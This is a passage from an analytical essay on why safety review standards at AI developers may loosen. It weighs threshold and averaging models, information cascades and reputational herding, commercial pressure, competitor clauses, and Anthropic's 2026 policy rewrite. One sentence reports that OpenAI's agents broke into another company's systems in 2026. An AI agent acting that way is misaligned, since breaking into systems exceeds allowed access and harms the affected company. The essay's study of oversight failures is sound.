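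People may also conceal their opinions until it seems safe to express them. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this preference falsification and used it to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government pretend otherwise while the opposition looks weak. Then a minor event makes the opposition look slightly stronger, a few people speak up, and others find that they can too. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran recalls that weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience he would not live to see the great revolution.

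A review team could reverse its position in the same way. Suppose nine of ten reviewers privately think a testing rule is too strict. One would say so after one colleague had, another after two had, and so on up to nine. The tenth reviewer sincerely supports the rule. Nobody speaks first, so the team appears to support it unanimously. Then the tenth reviewer leaves, and the replacement immediately says the rule is excessive. The team's thresholds now run from 0 to 9, so each objection prompts another until all ten have objected. Managers would probably blame the newcomer for changing everyone's mind, although the other nine had thought the rule too strict all along.

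People can also hide a preference for strictness. Granovetter discusses interviews with delinquent boys. Most did not think their crimes were right or particularly want to commit them, but they could not admit this without losing status. Reviewers who privately regret a lenient practice could be in a similar position, and one open objection might restore the earlier standard.

Kuran's account is hard to check after the event. He points out that a successful revolution looks inevitable in hindsight because it exposes conflicts that people had hidden. After a standard collapses, reviewers also have a reason to claim they always doubted it, so their recollections would be poor evidence of what they believed before.

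### How well this fits safety review

Granovetter's model is about a choice between two actions. Some review decisions have that form, since a company either releases a model or doesn't, and a reviewer either objects or stays silent. Many others are matters of degree, such as when a reviewer asks for somewhat less testing than she did last year. A count of relaxed reviewers would therefore depend on how large a reduction in testing is treated as relaxing.

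Reviewers can also change their minds, whereas nobody who joins a riot in Granovetter's simplest version leaves it. He recognised that some people might join and later withdraw, and compared them to diners who avoid both empty and packed restaurants. A reviewer could relax once three colleagues have, then become strict again once eight have because she thinks somebody must be careful. With enough reviewers like her, a team might swing back and forth without settling.

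The model may also explain an outcome in a panel of about ten reviewers afterwards, but it would be a poor way to forecast one. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people switch back and made their behaviour slightly random. They drew many groups from one population, with personal thresholds set at the point where Granovetter had found his sudden jump. Groups of 1,000 all reached full participation within about ten rounds. Groups of ten still differed widely after 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points in the share taking part. Random behaviour can carry a group past a gap in its members' thresholds, but small groups have larger gaps and fewer people whose random behaviour could help.

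The model also explains little if reviewers are not responding to one another. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. He accepts that a threshold model is in effect falsified if most people would act, or refuse to act, regardless of what others did. Reviewers who all become lenient in the week before a launch may likewise be responding to the launch rather than to one another.

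Few direct tests exist. Granovetter reports one by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how women's characteristics related to their personal thresholds, then predicted the outcomes in the other five. When the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in personal thresholds, the model did far better than standard methods, and below that it did worse. Even the good results are doubtful because, as Granovetter notes, Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the adoptions. The test also concerns family planning in villages rather than professional judgement. There appear to be no published measurements of personal thresholds for reviewers at AI developers.

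### When the standard moves by degrees

Averaging models suit a graded standard better. Suppose each reviewer scores a model's apparent risk from 0 to 100 and accepts scores up to a limit. In the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person repeatedly replaces her own limit with a weighted average of everyone's. If nine reviewers have a limit of 20, one has a limit of 50, and all ten have equal weight, they agree on 23 after one round. If the lenient reviewer had started at 80, they would have agreed on 26. The model has no tipping point, and a colleague's effect is proportional to how far she differs from the rest.

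Averaging alone can't make a team more lenient than its most lenient member was at the start. The standard can keep falling only if something keeps adding leniency, such as a series of lenient recruits or constant commercial pressure. On the accepted-exceptions view, the standard can keep falling without these additional influences.

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, extended the model so that people's starting opinions keep some hold on them. In a common form of their model,

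new standard = s × (weighted average of everyone's current standards) + (1 − s) × (own starting standard)

where s, between 0 and 1, measures how open a reviewer is to influence. DeGroot's model is the limiting case in which s reaches 1. Below that, disagreement can last indefinitely, because each reviewer keeps returning part of the way to where she began.

A reviewer who never yields has a large effect in DeGroot's model. Suppose nine reviewers have slipped to 50 while the tenth stays at 20, and the nine give all ten equal weight. Their distance from her shrinks by a tenth each round, so more than half of it is gone after seven rounds, and eventually all nine come back to 20.

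Her effect is smaller if the others are attached to their own positions. Let w be the weight that they give her. The share of the original gap that closes in the end is

s × w / (1 − s × (1 − w))

With w at 0.1 and s at 0.8, this is about 29%, so the nine settle near 41. If she is senior enough for w to be 0.3, it is about 55%, and they settle near 34. By the same arithmetic, an executive who always favours release could pull a strict panel towards leniency, and the pull is stronger when the panel gives more weight to rank. If an ordinary panel has one unyielding member at 20 and another at 50, with equal weights and s at 1 for the other eight, those eight end up at 35 and the panel never reaches agreement.

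### What to expect if reviewers have personal thresholds

The threshold model's best-known prediction, a sudden change, depends on how the personal thresholds are spread. In the team with personal thresholds from 0 to 9, one more reviewer relaxes in each round, which would look like steady drift from outside. If the thresholds are instead 0, 1 and eight 2s, two reviewers relax one after the other and then the remaining eight relax together. Slow drift is therefore consistent with the threshold model. Averaging can also produce a sudden change in the votes, so such a change does not prove the threshold model. If ten reviewers' limits move gradually from 23 to 26, their votes on an AI model with a risk score of 25 go from ten refusals to ten approvals. An information cascade can also produce a run of approvals, and distinguishing it from a threshold effect takes more specific tests.

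The model also predicts that outcomes will depend heavily on who joins and who leaves. Suppose a company fills a panel of ten at random from a large pool of candidates, in which personal thresholds from 0 to 9 are equally common. There is a 35% chance that the panel has nobody at 0, in which case nobody relaxes. There is a 13% chance that exactly one person relaxes, and a 24% chance that all ten do. Panels recruited in the same way could therefore have opposite records. Rotating the membership would amount to drawing again, which could make a lenient panel strict or a strict one lenient.

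A single holdout can have a large effect, depending on whom she would otherwise have influenced. In the team with personal thresholds from 0 to 9, if the reviewer at 1 decides never to relax, only the reviewer at 0 relaxes. Her decision keeps nine people strict, including herself. If the reviewer at 9 makes the same decision, the other nine still relax. In an averaging model, a holdout's effect depends instead on how much weight others give her and how open they are to influence. Under the threshold model, early objections are therefore much more valuable than late ones to a company that wants to protect its standard.

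An objection can keep colleagues from relaxing their standards only if they can see it. A reviewer who dissents in a private memo to the company's leadership may affect the decision on that model, but as far as her colleagues know, she agreed. The public record doesn't show whether reviewers at the leading developers can see one another's recommendations before they make their own.

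## The view that reviewers reasonably defer to earlier approvals

When a reviewer sees that a colleague has approved a model, she has some evidence that it is safe, because the colleague presumably had a reason. She may then approve it despite a worrying test result, even if she has no desire to fit in and no fear for her job. An information cascade starts when earlier decisions outweigh any evidence a person could find herself, so she follows them whatever she finds. The group can then reach the wrong answer even though each member acts sensibly.

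Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) set out the standard model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, with academic publishing as one example. A referee who hears that another journal has rejected a paper should think a little less of it. A third referee who hears of two rejections should think even less of it, although the second rejection may have been heavily influenced by the first. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model in the same year.

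### Why the third reviewer ignores her own evidence

Suppose that Ruth, Sam and Tara decide in that order whether to approve a model. Each has private evidence that points to "safe" or "unsafe" and is right with probability p, which is above one half. Their errors are independent. Each sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Before anyone looks, the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer approves if she thinks the model is probably safe, and tosses a coin if she thinks the odds are even.

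By Bayes' rule, favourable evidence multiplies the odds that the model is safe by p/(1−p), and unfavourable evidence divides them by the same factor. If p is 0.7, that factor is 7/3, or about 2.3.

Ruth follows her own evidence, so her approval tells Sam what she found. If Sam's evidence is also favourable, he approves. If it is unfavourable, it cancels hers and he tosses a coin. He therefore approves with probability (1+p)/2 if the model is safe and (2−p)/2 if it is unsafe. If Ruth and Sam have both approved and Tara's own evidence is unfavourable, her odds that the model is safe are

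[p/(1−p)] × [(1+p)/(2−p)] × [(1−p)/p] = (1+p)/(2−p)

Tara's evidence cancels Ruth's, so her decision depends on Sam's approval, which always counts in the model's favour. If p is 0.7, she puts the chance that the model is safe at 57% and approves. She would also have approved with favourable evidence, so the next reviewer learns nothing from her approval. That reviewer is in the same position Tara was in, as is every later reviewer.

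Ten signatures can therefore provide only as much evidence as two. In this example, they justify about 75% confidence that the model is safe, whereas ten independent favourable findings would justify more than 99.9%.

### How often the group is wrong

Suppose the model is in fact unsafe. Ruth and Sam both approve it with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, and both refuse it with probability p(1+p)/2. Otherwise they disagree, their decisions cancel, and the next two reviewers start afresh. The chance that the sequence ends in a cascade of approvals is therefore

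(1−p)(2−p) / [2(1−p+p²)]

This is about 25% when p is 0.7. A reviewer who decided alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so deferring is reasonable for her, but the group wastes most of what its members know. The last column below shows how the group would do if ten reviewers pooled their evidence and followed the majority, with a coin toss for ties.

| Each reviewer's evidence is right | Wrong if she decides alone | Wrong cascade | Wrong if ten pool their evidence |
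|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 40% | 37% | 27% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.1% |

Cascades also start quickly. Even if each reviewer's evidence is almost worthless, the chance that no cascade has started after ten reviewers is below 0.1%. The order of the evidence can decide the outcome. If two reviewers have favourable evidence and two have unfavourable evidence, all four may approve if the favourable pair goes first, or refuse if the unfavourable pair does.

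Most models are probably safe, but the calculation from even odds can still apply because approving an unsafe model is worse than blocking a safe one. If 90% of models are safe and a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, a reviewer is as undecided before she looks as she would be at even odds, so the same calculation applies. If she thought a wrong approval was only three times as bad, she would approve whatever she found, and the cascade would begin with the first reviewer.

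### When a respected reviewer makes it worse

Suppose everybody knows that Ruth is right 72% of the time and the others 70%. Her evidence now slightly outweighs Sam's, so he copies her even when his own evidence conflicts with hers, and everyone after him does the same. The whole panel is wrong 28% of the time instead of 25%. Ruth would have to be right more than 75% of the time for her advantage to help the panel. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch show that later reviewers would do better if she were slightly less accurate than Sam, because he would then use his own evidence.

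Some courts have tried to prevent this by having senior judges vote last. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of research since the original model, give the ancient Sanhedrin and some US Navy courts as examples. But Alpern and Chen (2021), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, found that three people deciding by majority do best when the person of middling ability votes first, then the ablest, then the least able. If the ablest votes first, the others may copy her, and if she votes last, the other two may already have decided the outcome.

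Suppose two members of a panel are right 70% of the time and the third 80%, and their evidence points only to safe or unsafe. If the most able member votes first, the others copy her and the panel is right 80% of the time. If she votes second, it is right about 83% of the time. Alpern and Chen also found that members of similar ability do better when they vote simultaneously, and that the most able should vote first if members reveal their evidence as they vote.

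An overconfident reviewer can be useful in this setting. She follows her own evidence when a more modest colleague would defer to earlier approvals, so the other reviewers at least learn what her evidence was.

### Copying colleagues to look competent

An expert may also copy others to protect her reputation. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes a 1990 model of this reputational herding by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and neither knows whether he is a good one. Good managers all receive the same informative signal, while bad ones receive noise. If the two disagree, observers can tell that at least one is bad, so the second may copy the first against his own evidence. If the investment then fails, they share the blame, because the same misleading signal could have fooled two good managers.

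The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen found in 2001 that experts may herd in this way even if their evidence is independent, and that improving the order in which they speak only partly helps. They also found that raising the quality of some members can worsen the herding, so a highly respected newcomer may leave the decision-maker with less information than before. They later showed that an expert who cares about her reputation can at best convey which way her evidence points, not how strongly. On a safety panel, an approval from such a reviewer could mean anything from "clearly safe" to "just about acceptable".

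Tara believed that approval was right, but a reviewer who copies earlier approvals to protect her reputation may sign off an AI model that she thinks is unsafe, and more test data won't necessarily stop her. Models of reputational herding usually assume that observers later learn who was right. In safety review they often won't, and a reviewer's reputation may then depend more on whether respected colleagues agreed with her, which would strengthen her incentive to copy them.

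### How well the assumptions fit safety review

The most obvious objection is that reviewers talk to one another and share test data. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Anthropic's staff criticise a common draft. If reviewers could see all of one another's evidence, enough unfavourable findings would eventually overturn an early run of approvals. A flawed test could still mislead every reviewer at once, but the error would then come from the test rather than from deference to earlier approvals.

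However, a reviewer's evidence includes her judgement of how far to trust a test and whether a safeguard will hold, and a written sign-off often records her conclusion without her doubts, much as NASA's one-page chart on the O-rings left out temperature. "Safeguards adequate" might mean that she was firmly convinced or that her decision was close to Sam's coin toss. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues points out that people usually communicate in such coarse categories. Later reviewers could ask for the reasons, but if asking takes even a little effort, wrong cascades remain possible, because at some point following is easier.

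Cascades should be rarer when people explain their decisions to those who decide later. The legal scholar Eric Talley made this argument about courts, where judges write opinions as well as rulings. More detailed ratings can help too. In one example in the survey, people choose a number between 0 (surely false) and 1 (surely true), and their evidence is right 70% of the time. Offering five numbers instead of three cuts the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when the evidence is right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three.

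The standard model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that every reviewer gets her evidence without effort. Suppose instead that checking an AI model takes some effort. Sam knows that unfavourable evidence would only bring him back to even odds, so he can never do better by checking than by copying Ruth. He doesn't check, and neither does anyone after him, so ten signatures reflect only one person's evidence. A reviewer with several models to assess before a launch is in a similar position.

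Reviewers also don't always decide in sequence. Panel members who all vote at once can't start a cascade in that vote, although some panels vote in turn, as advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration once did. At AI developers, the sequence is more obvious between levels of authority and stages of deployment. An advisory group makes a recommendation before the leadership decides, and at OpenAI a model that has passed review for internal use is later reviewed for release. Those who decide later usually know about the earlier approval.

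Finally, reviewers who meet repeatedly should have a chance to correct their mistakes, but they may do so slowly. Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, modelled people who receive new private evidence in every period and see one another's decisions, but not one another's evidence. They eventually learn the truth, but if the evidence follows a normal distribution, a group of any size learns more slowly in the long run than four people who share their evidence. A panel of 20 would therefore use at most a fifth of what its members know. After a wrong consensus forms, each member's own evidence typically soon points the other way, but all of them may stay with the consensus for a long time because each treats the others' decisions as evidence for it.

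This result holds only if the question stays the same from one meeting to the next. Each new AI model raises partly new questions, so the result applies best to questions that recur, such as whether a particular kind of safeguard can be trusted.

### Why one disclosure can undo a cascade

In a threshold model, each person who relaxes their standards adds to the pressure on the rest, but in a cascade, later approvals give reviewers no further reason to approve, because they reflect only the evidence of the people who started it. After Ruth and Sam approve, the odds that the model is safe are about 3 to 1, and they would be the same after a thousand more approvals.

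If an outside laboratory then publishes an unfavourable result that is as reliable as one reviewer's evidence, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1. The next reviewer's decision then depends on her own evidence again, and she refuses if it is unfavourable. If the published result came from a source that was right 88% of the time, she would refuse regardless of her own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a disclosure can break a long cascade even if it is slightly less informative than one person's private evidence.

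If the same laboratory instead published before anyone had decided, and its result was slightly more reliable than a single reviewer's evidence, every reviewer would follow it and none would reveal their own evidence. A headline test score that circulates before a panel meets could have this effect.

Real cascades may also be harder to break than the theory implies, because people count the same evidence more than once. A reviewer who mistook ten approvals for ten independent findings would be 99.98% sure that the model was safe, and would still be 99.95% sure after one unfavourable result. The 2021 survey describes models in which people make this mistake and can become ever more certain of a wrong answer.

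### From one wrong decision to a lower standard

A cascade explains how a panel can get one decision wrong, but not a lasting drop in the standard, because the level of apparent risk at which Tara would refuse the model never changed. Her colleagues' approvals only made the model look less risky to her. An observer who compared her decisions only with her own test results would wrongly conclude that she had become lenient.

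Cascades can also make people stricter. The survey describes a 2010 study by Juanjuan Zhang, which found that American patients waiting for a kidney transplant treat earlier patients' refusals of a kidney as a sign of poor quality, so some usable kidneys are wasted. Whether it makes people stricter or more lenient, a cascade concerns a single choice, so the first reviewer should look at her own evidence again when the next AI model arrives.

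The mistake lasts only if reviewers treat earlier approvals as evidence about later models. Suppose that reviewers of a new model start with the 75% belief in safety that the approvals of the previous one justified. If the first reviewer then finds unfavourable evidence, she is still 57% sure that the new model is safe, so she approves it. Everyone after her does too, and nobody's evidence about the new model affects the decision.

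Deferring to an earlier model's approval is reasonable only if the two models are very likely to be alike. If p is 0.7, the first reviewer relies on her own evidence once there is a little more than a one in ten chance that one model is safe and the other unsafe. Developers build new models to be more capable than the old ones, so a careful reviewer should seldom carry an approval over in full. Doing so treats precedent as proof, much as NASA did in 1985 when it cited its 1984 review of the O-rings.

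Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, whose model the survey also covers, argue that wrong precedents can persist among American appeal courts because the Supreme Court rarely reviews questions on which those courts agree. A mistaken approval could survive at a company for a similar reason, since its leadership may pay little attention to unanimous approvals. Concern for their reputation could also discourage reviewers from correcting the mistake. In a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, which Valsecchi summarises, experts eventually become reluctant to act on new information because changing their minds would suggest that they had been wrong before. A reviewer who accepted a weakness in one AI model would then have a reason not to object to it in the next.

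Mistakes carried over from earlier reviews would lower the standard only if wrong approvals lasted longer than wrong refusals. This is plausible, because a team whose model is refused has a strong reason to come back with more tests, while nobody has as strong a reason to reopen an approval. It remains untested, because no AI developer appears to have published the order in which its reviewers reached their judgements or what each of them knew at the time.

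## The view that commercial pressure or open revision explains the change

Reviewers at an AI developer could all become more lenient without influencing one another. Competition and management might push them all in the same direction, or the company might openly change the rules they apply.

### Pressure that reaches everyone at once

Signal detection theory can show how a common cause lowers a standard. A reviewer who wants to keep the expected cost of her mistakes as low as possible should set her cut-off at

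c = ln(odds that a model is safe × cost of blocking a safe model ÷ cost of approving an unsafe one) / d′

When 10 in every 100 models are unsafe, the hypothetical panel that blocks 90% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones behaves as though approving an unsafe model were about 14 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If a launch date then makes the delay from blocking a safe model seem twice as bad, the ratio falls to about seven. The cut-off rises by ln 2 / 2.1, or about 0.33, and the panel now blocks 83% of unsafe models and 12% of safe ones. The same pressure would raise the cut-off just as much for a reviewer who never heard a colleague's opinion.

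In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that commercial pressure would lead companies to abandon their voluntary responsible scaling policies (RSPs). They wrote that "RSPs on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher quotes this prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. RSP is Anthropic's name for its safety framework and a common name for similar frameworks.

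Hermle and Leicht argue that a leading developer needs enormous amounts of computing power, which only large technology companies and big investors can pay for. These backers want a return, so they would hesitate to spend billions on a model that the developer might withhold for reasons beyond its own legal liability, especially if a less cautious developer would take the money. A company that starts out cautious must therefore act much like one that maximises profit, or lose its place to one that does. Their example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft, the company's main backer, came close to hiring away much of the staff, and Altman was back within days.

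On this view, a safety framework lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to, because nobody outside the company can enforce it. The reviewers may be as careful as ever, but leaders can overrule them, give them less time or weaken the rule they apply, and none of this requires anyone to be dishonest.

Hermle and Leicht concede that safety is often profitable, since customers want reliable products. But "easily" is too strong. Companies in other industries keep some costly voluntary promises because breaking them looks hypocritical, upsets staff and may expose the company to claims that it misled investors. Hermle and Leicht also noted that Meta had no framework at the time and seemed to suffer little for it, but Meta has since published one.

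OpenAI's conduct in 2026 also fits the prediction poorly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said that this hurt its competitive position. However, OpenAI took these steps in a year when its agents had broken into another company's systems, so weak safeguards had become commercially damaging too. The episode counts against the idea that commercial interests always loosen a standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is independent of them.

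### How rival firms become one another's peers

Some frameworks include a clause that lets the developer respond to competition. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier position that it would not release any model above "medium risk". OpenAI has since rewritten the framework and may have changed the clause.

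The clause makes sense for a single decision, because a model adds less danger once a rival's model is available without safeguards. It becomes a problem when several firms reason this way in turn.

Suppose firms A, B and C have equally capable models, and people who want to misuse a model always find the firm with the weakest safeguards. The invented figures below give the share of misuse attempts each firm stops.

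| Step | A | B | C | Attempts that succeed at the weakest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| C releases a new model with weaker safeguards | 95% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| B adjusts, but stays above C | 95% | 65% | 60% | 40% |
| A adjusts, but stays above both | 70% | 65% | 60% | 40% |
| C repairs its safeguards | 70% | 65% | 90% | 35% |

A and B could both meet conditions like OpenAI's. Each stays more protective than the rivals that relaxed before it, and neither makes matters worse at the time, because the attackers are already using C. The harm appears only when C repairs its safeguards. The attackers then move to B, whereas their success rate would have returned to 10% if A and B had not relaxed their own safeguards. If B alone then returns to 90%, the attackers move to A, and their success rate falls only from 35% to 30%. Each firm can truthfully report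 that it adds little to the danger, even though the three together have made misuse three times as likely to succeed.

In the threshold model, B lowers its requirement after one rival does, and A after two do. The firms are peers, and a lower requirement spreads between them. Inside B, every reviewer receives the new requirement at the same time, so a researcher who studied only B would find a common cause and no sign that colleagues had influenced one another.

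Two things could stop the sequence. The clause permits an adjustment but doesn't require one, so A could decline. Firms also often can't see enough of a rival's safeguards to confirm that they are weaker. This should slow the honest use of such a clause, but it also lets a firm assume the worst about its competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains promises, mostly about models able to automate AI research, that depend on competitors in a different way. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will "meet or exceed" their level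 of risk reduction, delaying its own model if necessary.

One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it does not commit to one. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

Competitors can also raise a developer's standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and that it could adopt at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model while doing so. OpenAI's proposal of December 2026 would go further by having all developers show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed limits on capability, so that a cautious firm need not fall behind. The limits and the way to pass the first check are still undecided.

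### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

The second account is that companies change their standards openly and for reasons. The strongest evidence for it is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

The earlier versions relied on "if-then" promises. Anthropic defined levels of capability and matched them with sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The basic promise did not depend on what other developers did, although the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it.

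Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals do. It also moved the company's most demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the whole industry.

This version also added duties. It introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic says it will admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if other companies' models make its own contribution look small. It also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic grades itself against these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. It says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

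Outside review also became a stated aim, but Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which each developer would be safer if all held back but falls behind if it holds back alone. Anthropic writes that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

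Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the rewrite, puts more weight on flaws in the original's design. He thinks the old policy worked well where it set a hard but reachable target. It got many parts of Anthropic to cooperate on preventing jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards, to keep people from using its models to build chemical or biological weapons. But people generally understood the policy's next level to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without a pause that might last for years.

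Declaring that a model had crossed the capability threshold would have greatly damaged Anthropic. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, but he does not believe that the company made unreasonable calls as a result.

Karnofsky's admission is rare first-hand testimony about pressure on safety assessments inside a leading developer, and it supports the idea of a common cause. He had a reason to make the old policy look harmful, since he was defending its replacement, but the admission is more credible because it doesn't flatter his employer. His assurance that the pressure changed nothing is weaker evidence, because people who make decisions under pressure are not well placed to judge its effect on them, and outsiders cannot check the decisions he has in mind.

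Anthropic's explanation and Karnofsky's personal one are also slightly in tension. Anthropic presents the rewrite as a response to competition, yet it says that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses while careless ones continue, has not yet arisen. Karnofsky says that no recent discovery about danger or regulation prompted the change. Under the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, a revision that reflects learning should follow new safety information. Anthropic's experience of trying to apply the old policy provided some information about whether the rule was workable, but little about how dangerous the models are.

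### Is an openly lowered standard still lower?

Critics argue that publishing a weaker rule tells people about the danger without reducing it. Gallagher, who writes about company policies tracked by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, sees Anthropic's rewrite as part of a pattern in which companies back away from commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Some of her other examples are disputes over whether particular releases followed the rules. Anthropic's case is different because a company that changes a rule first does not break it. She expects that a system in which companies write their own rules "will converge on the weakest rules".

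The critics' strongest argument is about timing. A promise to pause is most useful when the company would rather not keep it. If Anthropic could drop the promise as that moment approached, outsiders have less reason to rely on whatever it promises next. Karnofsky replies that waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as keeping it became difficult. He also thinks some flexibility is good, since a company writing rules for a fast-changing technology will get some of them wrong.

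More fundamentally, the defenders argue that a rule nobody can keep distorts how people judge the evidence. The cut-off formula quantifies this effect. Suppose that the panel from the earlier example now decides whether models have crossed a capability threshold, and that it initially recognises 90% of the models that have. The company then requires a pause after every such finding, which makes a mistaken finding ten times as harmful. The best cut-off rises by ln 10 / 2.1, or about 1.1, so the panel recognises only 58% of the models that have crossed.

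A milder rule that left recognition at 90% would protect people better if its response removed more than about 64% as much risk as a pause, because 58 is about 64% of 90. The dispute is largely about whether the milder response would reach that threshold. A critic would say that non-binding goals fall far short of it, while a defender would say that a pause by one company removes little risk when its rivals continue, so the milder response would not have to remove much to reach it.

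Karnofsky adds that the evidence may stay ambiguous for years. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company pausing in such a period would probably not persuade any others to pause, and might look alarmist.

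The claim that the old rule had already distorted Anthropic's conclusions conflicts with the assurance that its past calls were all reasonable. If those calls were reasonable, the case for removing the rule rested on a forecast that it would distort later conclusions. Karnofsky can consistently hold that the pressure was wasteful and growing, but this is a weaker claim than that the old policy had corrupted the evidence.

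Gallagher writes that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is close to Anthropic's own explanation. She concludes that someone other than the companies should write the standards. Anthropic also thinks outside bodies would ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and it has kept its stricter recommendations partly in the hope that governments will adopt them. They disagree about what a company should do until then.

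Whichever side is right, the rewrite was not drift as defined here, because Anthropic published the change and its reasons. Not every revision has loosened the standards, either. In October 2024 Anthropic raised one of the triggers for a comprehensive assessment from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because it found that the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to approve external reviewers.

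The May 2025 revision is harder to classify. Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, in the same month it first brought the standard into force. The company argued that the threats in question did not call for such protection. That may be correct, but a company struggling to meet the standard would also have had reason to narrow it.

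### What these accounts predict that a peer effect does not

If commercial pressure is the cause, reviewers who never work together should become more lenient at about the same time. Under a peer effect, the change should spread between reviewers who work together and reach isolated reviewers late or never. Commercial pressure should also make reviewers most lenient when money is at stake. The same reviewers would be more lenient with a model the company intends to sell next month than with an equally risky one it has no plans to release.

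If commercial pressure explains the change, the cut-off should return to its earlier level once the pressure ends, for example when a launch is cancelled. A panel that has passed a tipping point, by contrast, stays lenient. Replacing the most lenient reviewer should also make little difference under commercial pressure, because her successor faces the same deadline.

If competitor clauses explain the change, the required safeguards should weaken after a rival's release, only in the area of capability concerned, and at several companies one after another. At OpenAI, the change should come with a public acknowledgement.

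If open revision explains the change, decisions should shift when a new rule takes effect, and only on the matters it covers. Open revision can also make reviewers stricter, as OpenAI's tightening in 2026 was meant to do. The most informative test would be to give current reviewers an old case and the old rules. If only the rules have changed, reviewers should decide the case as their predecessors did. If colleagues or commercial pressure have loosened reviewers' own standards, they should be more lenient than their predecessors, even under the old rules.

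Real cases may have more than one of these causes. For example, a company may rewrite a rule because its staff have already stopped applying it. Review decisions would then have loosened before the rule did, so dated records of individual reviews would matter more than the policy's published history.

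## Do professionals change their judgements because colleagues do?

In several other professions, people do change their judgements because colleagues do, usually by moderate amounts. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of peer effects among safety reviewers at an AI company, so the best evidence comes from patent examiners, financial advisers and police officers.

The competing accounts of drift first disagree about whether professionals change their judgements because colleagues do. If colleagues seldom had this influence, commercial pressure and open revision would start out as more likely explanations than a threshold effect or an information cascade.

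### Why similar colleagues prove little

Reviewers on a team may all be about equally lenient because they influenced one another, were alike before they joined, or face the same deadline. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) take these explanations from the economist Charles Manski in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, a study of financial advisers.

Many studies can't distinguish peer influence from other explanations. Ouellet, Hashimi and colleagues (2019), in *Network exposure and excessive use of force*, used complaint records to identify links among 8,642 Chicago police officers. Officers with complaints about excessive force were more likely to work with colleagues who had a history of it. The senior author, Andrew Papachristos, said in *Police officers' exposure to peers accused of misconduct shapes their subsequent behavior* (2019) that peers "may serve as social conduits" for misconduct. A violent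 district or a tolerant sergeant could also produce this pattern, as could officers seeking out partners like themselves.

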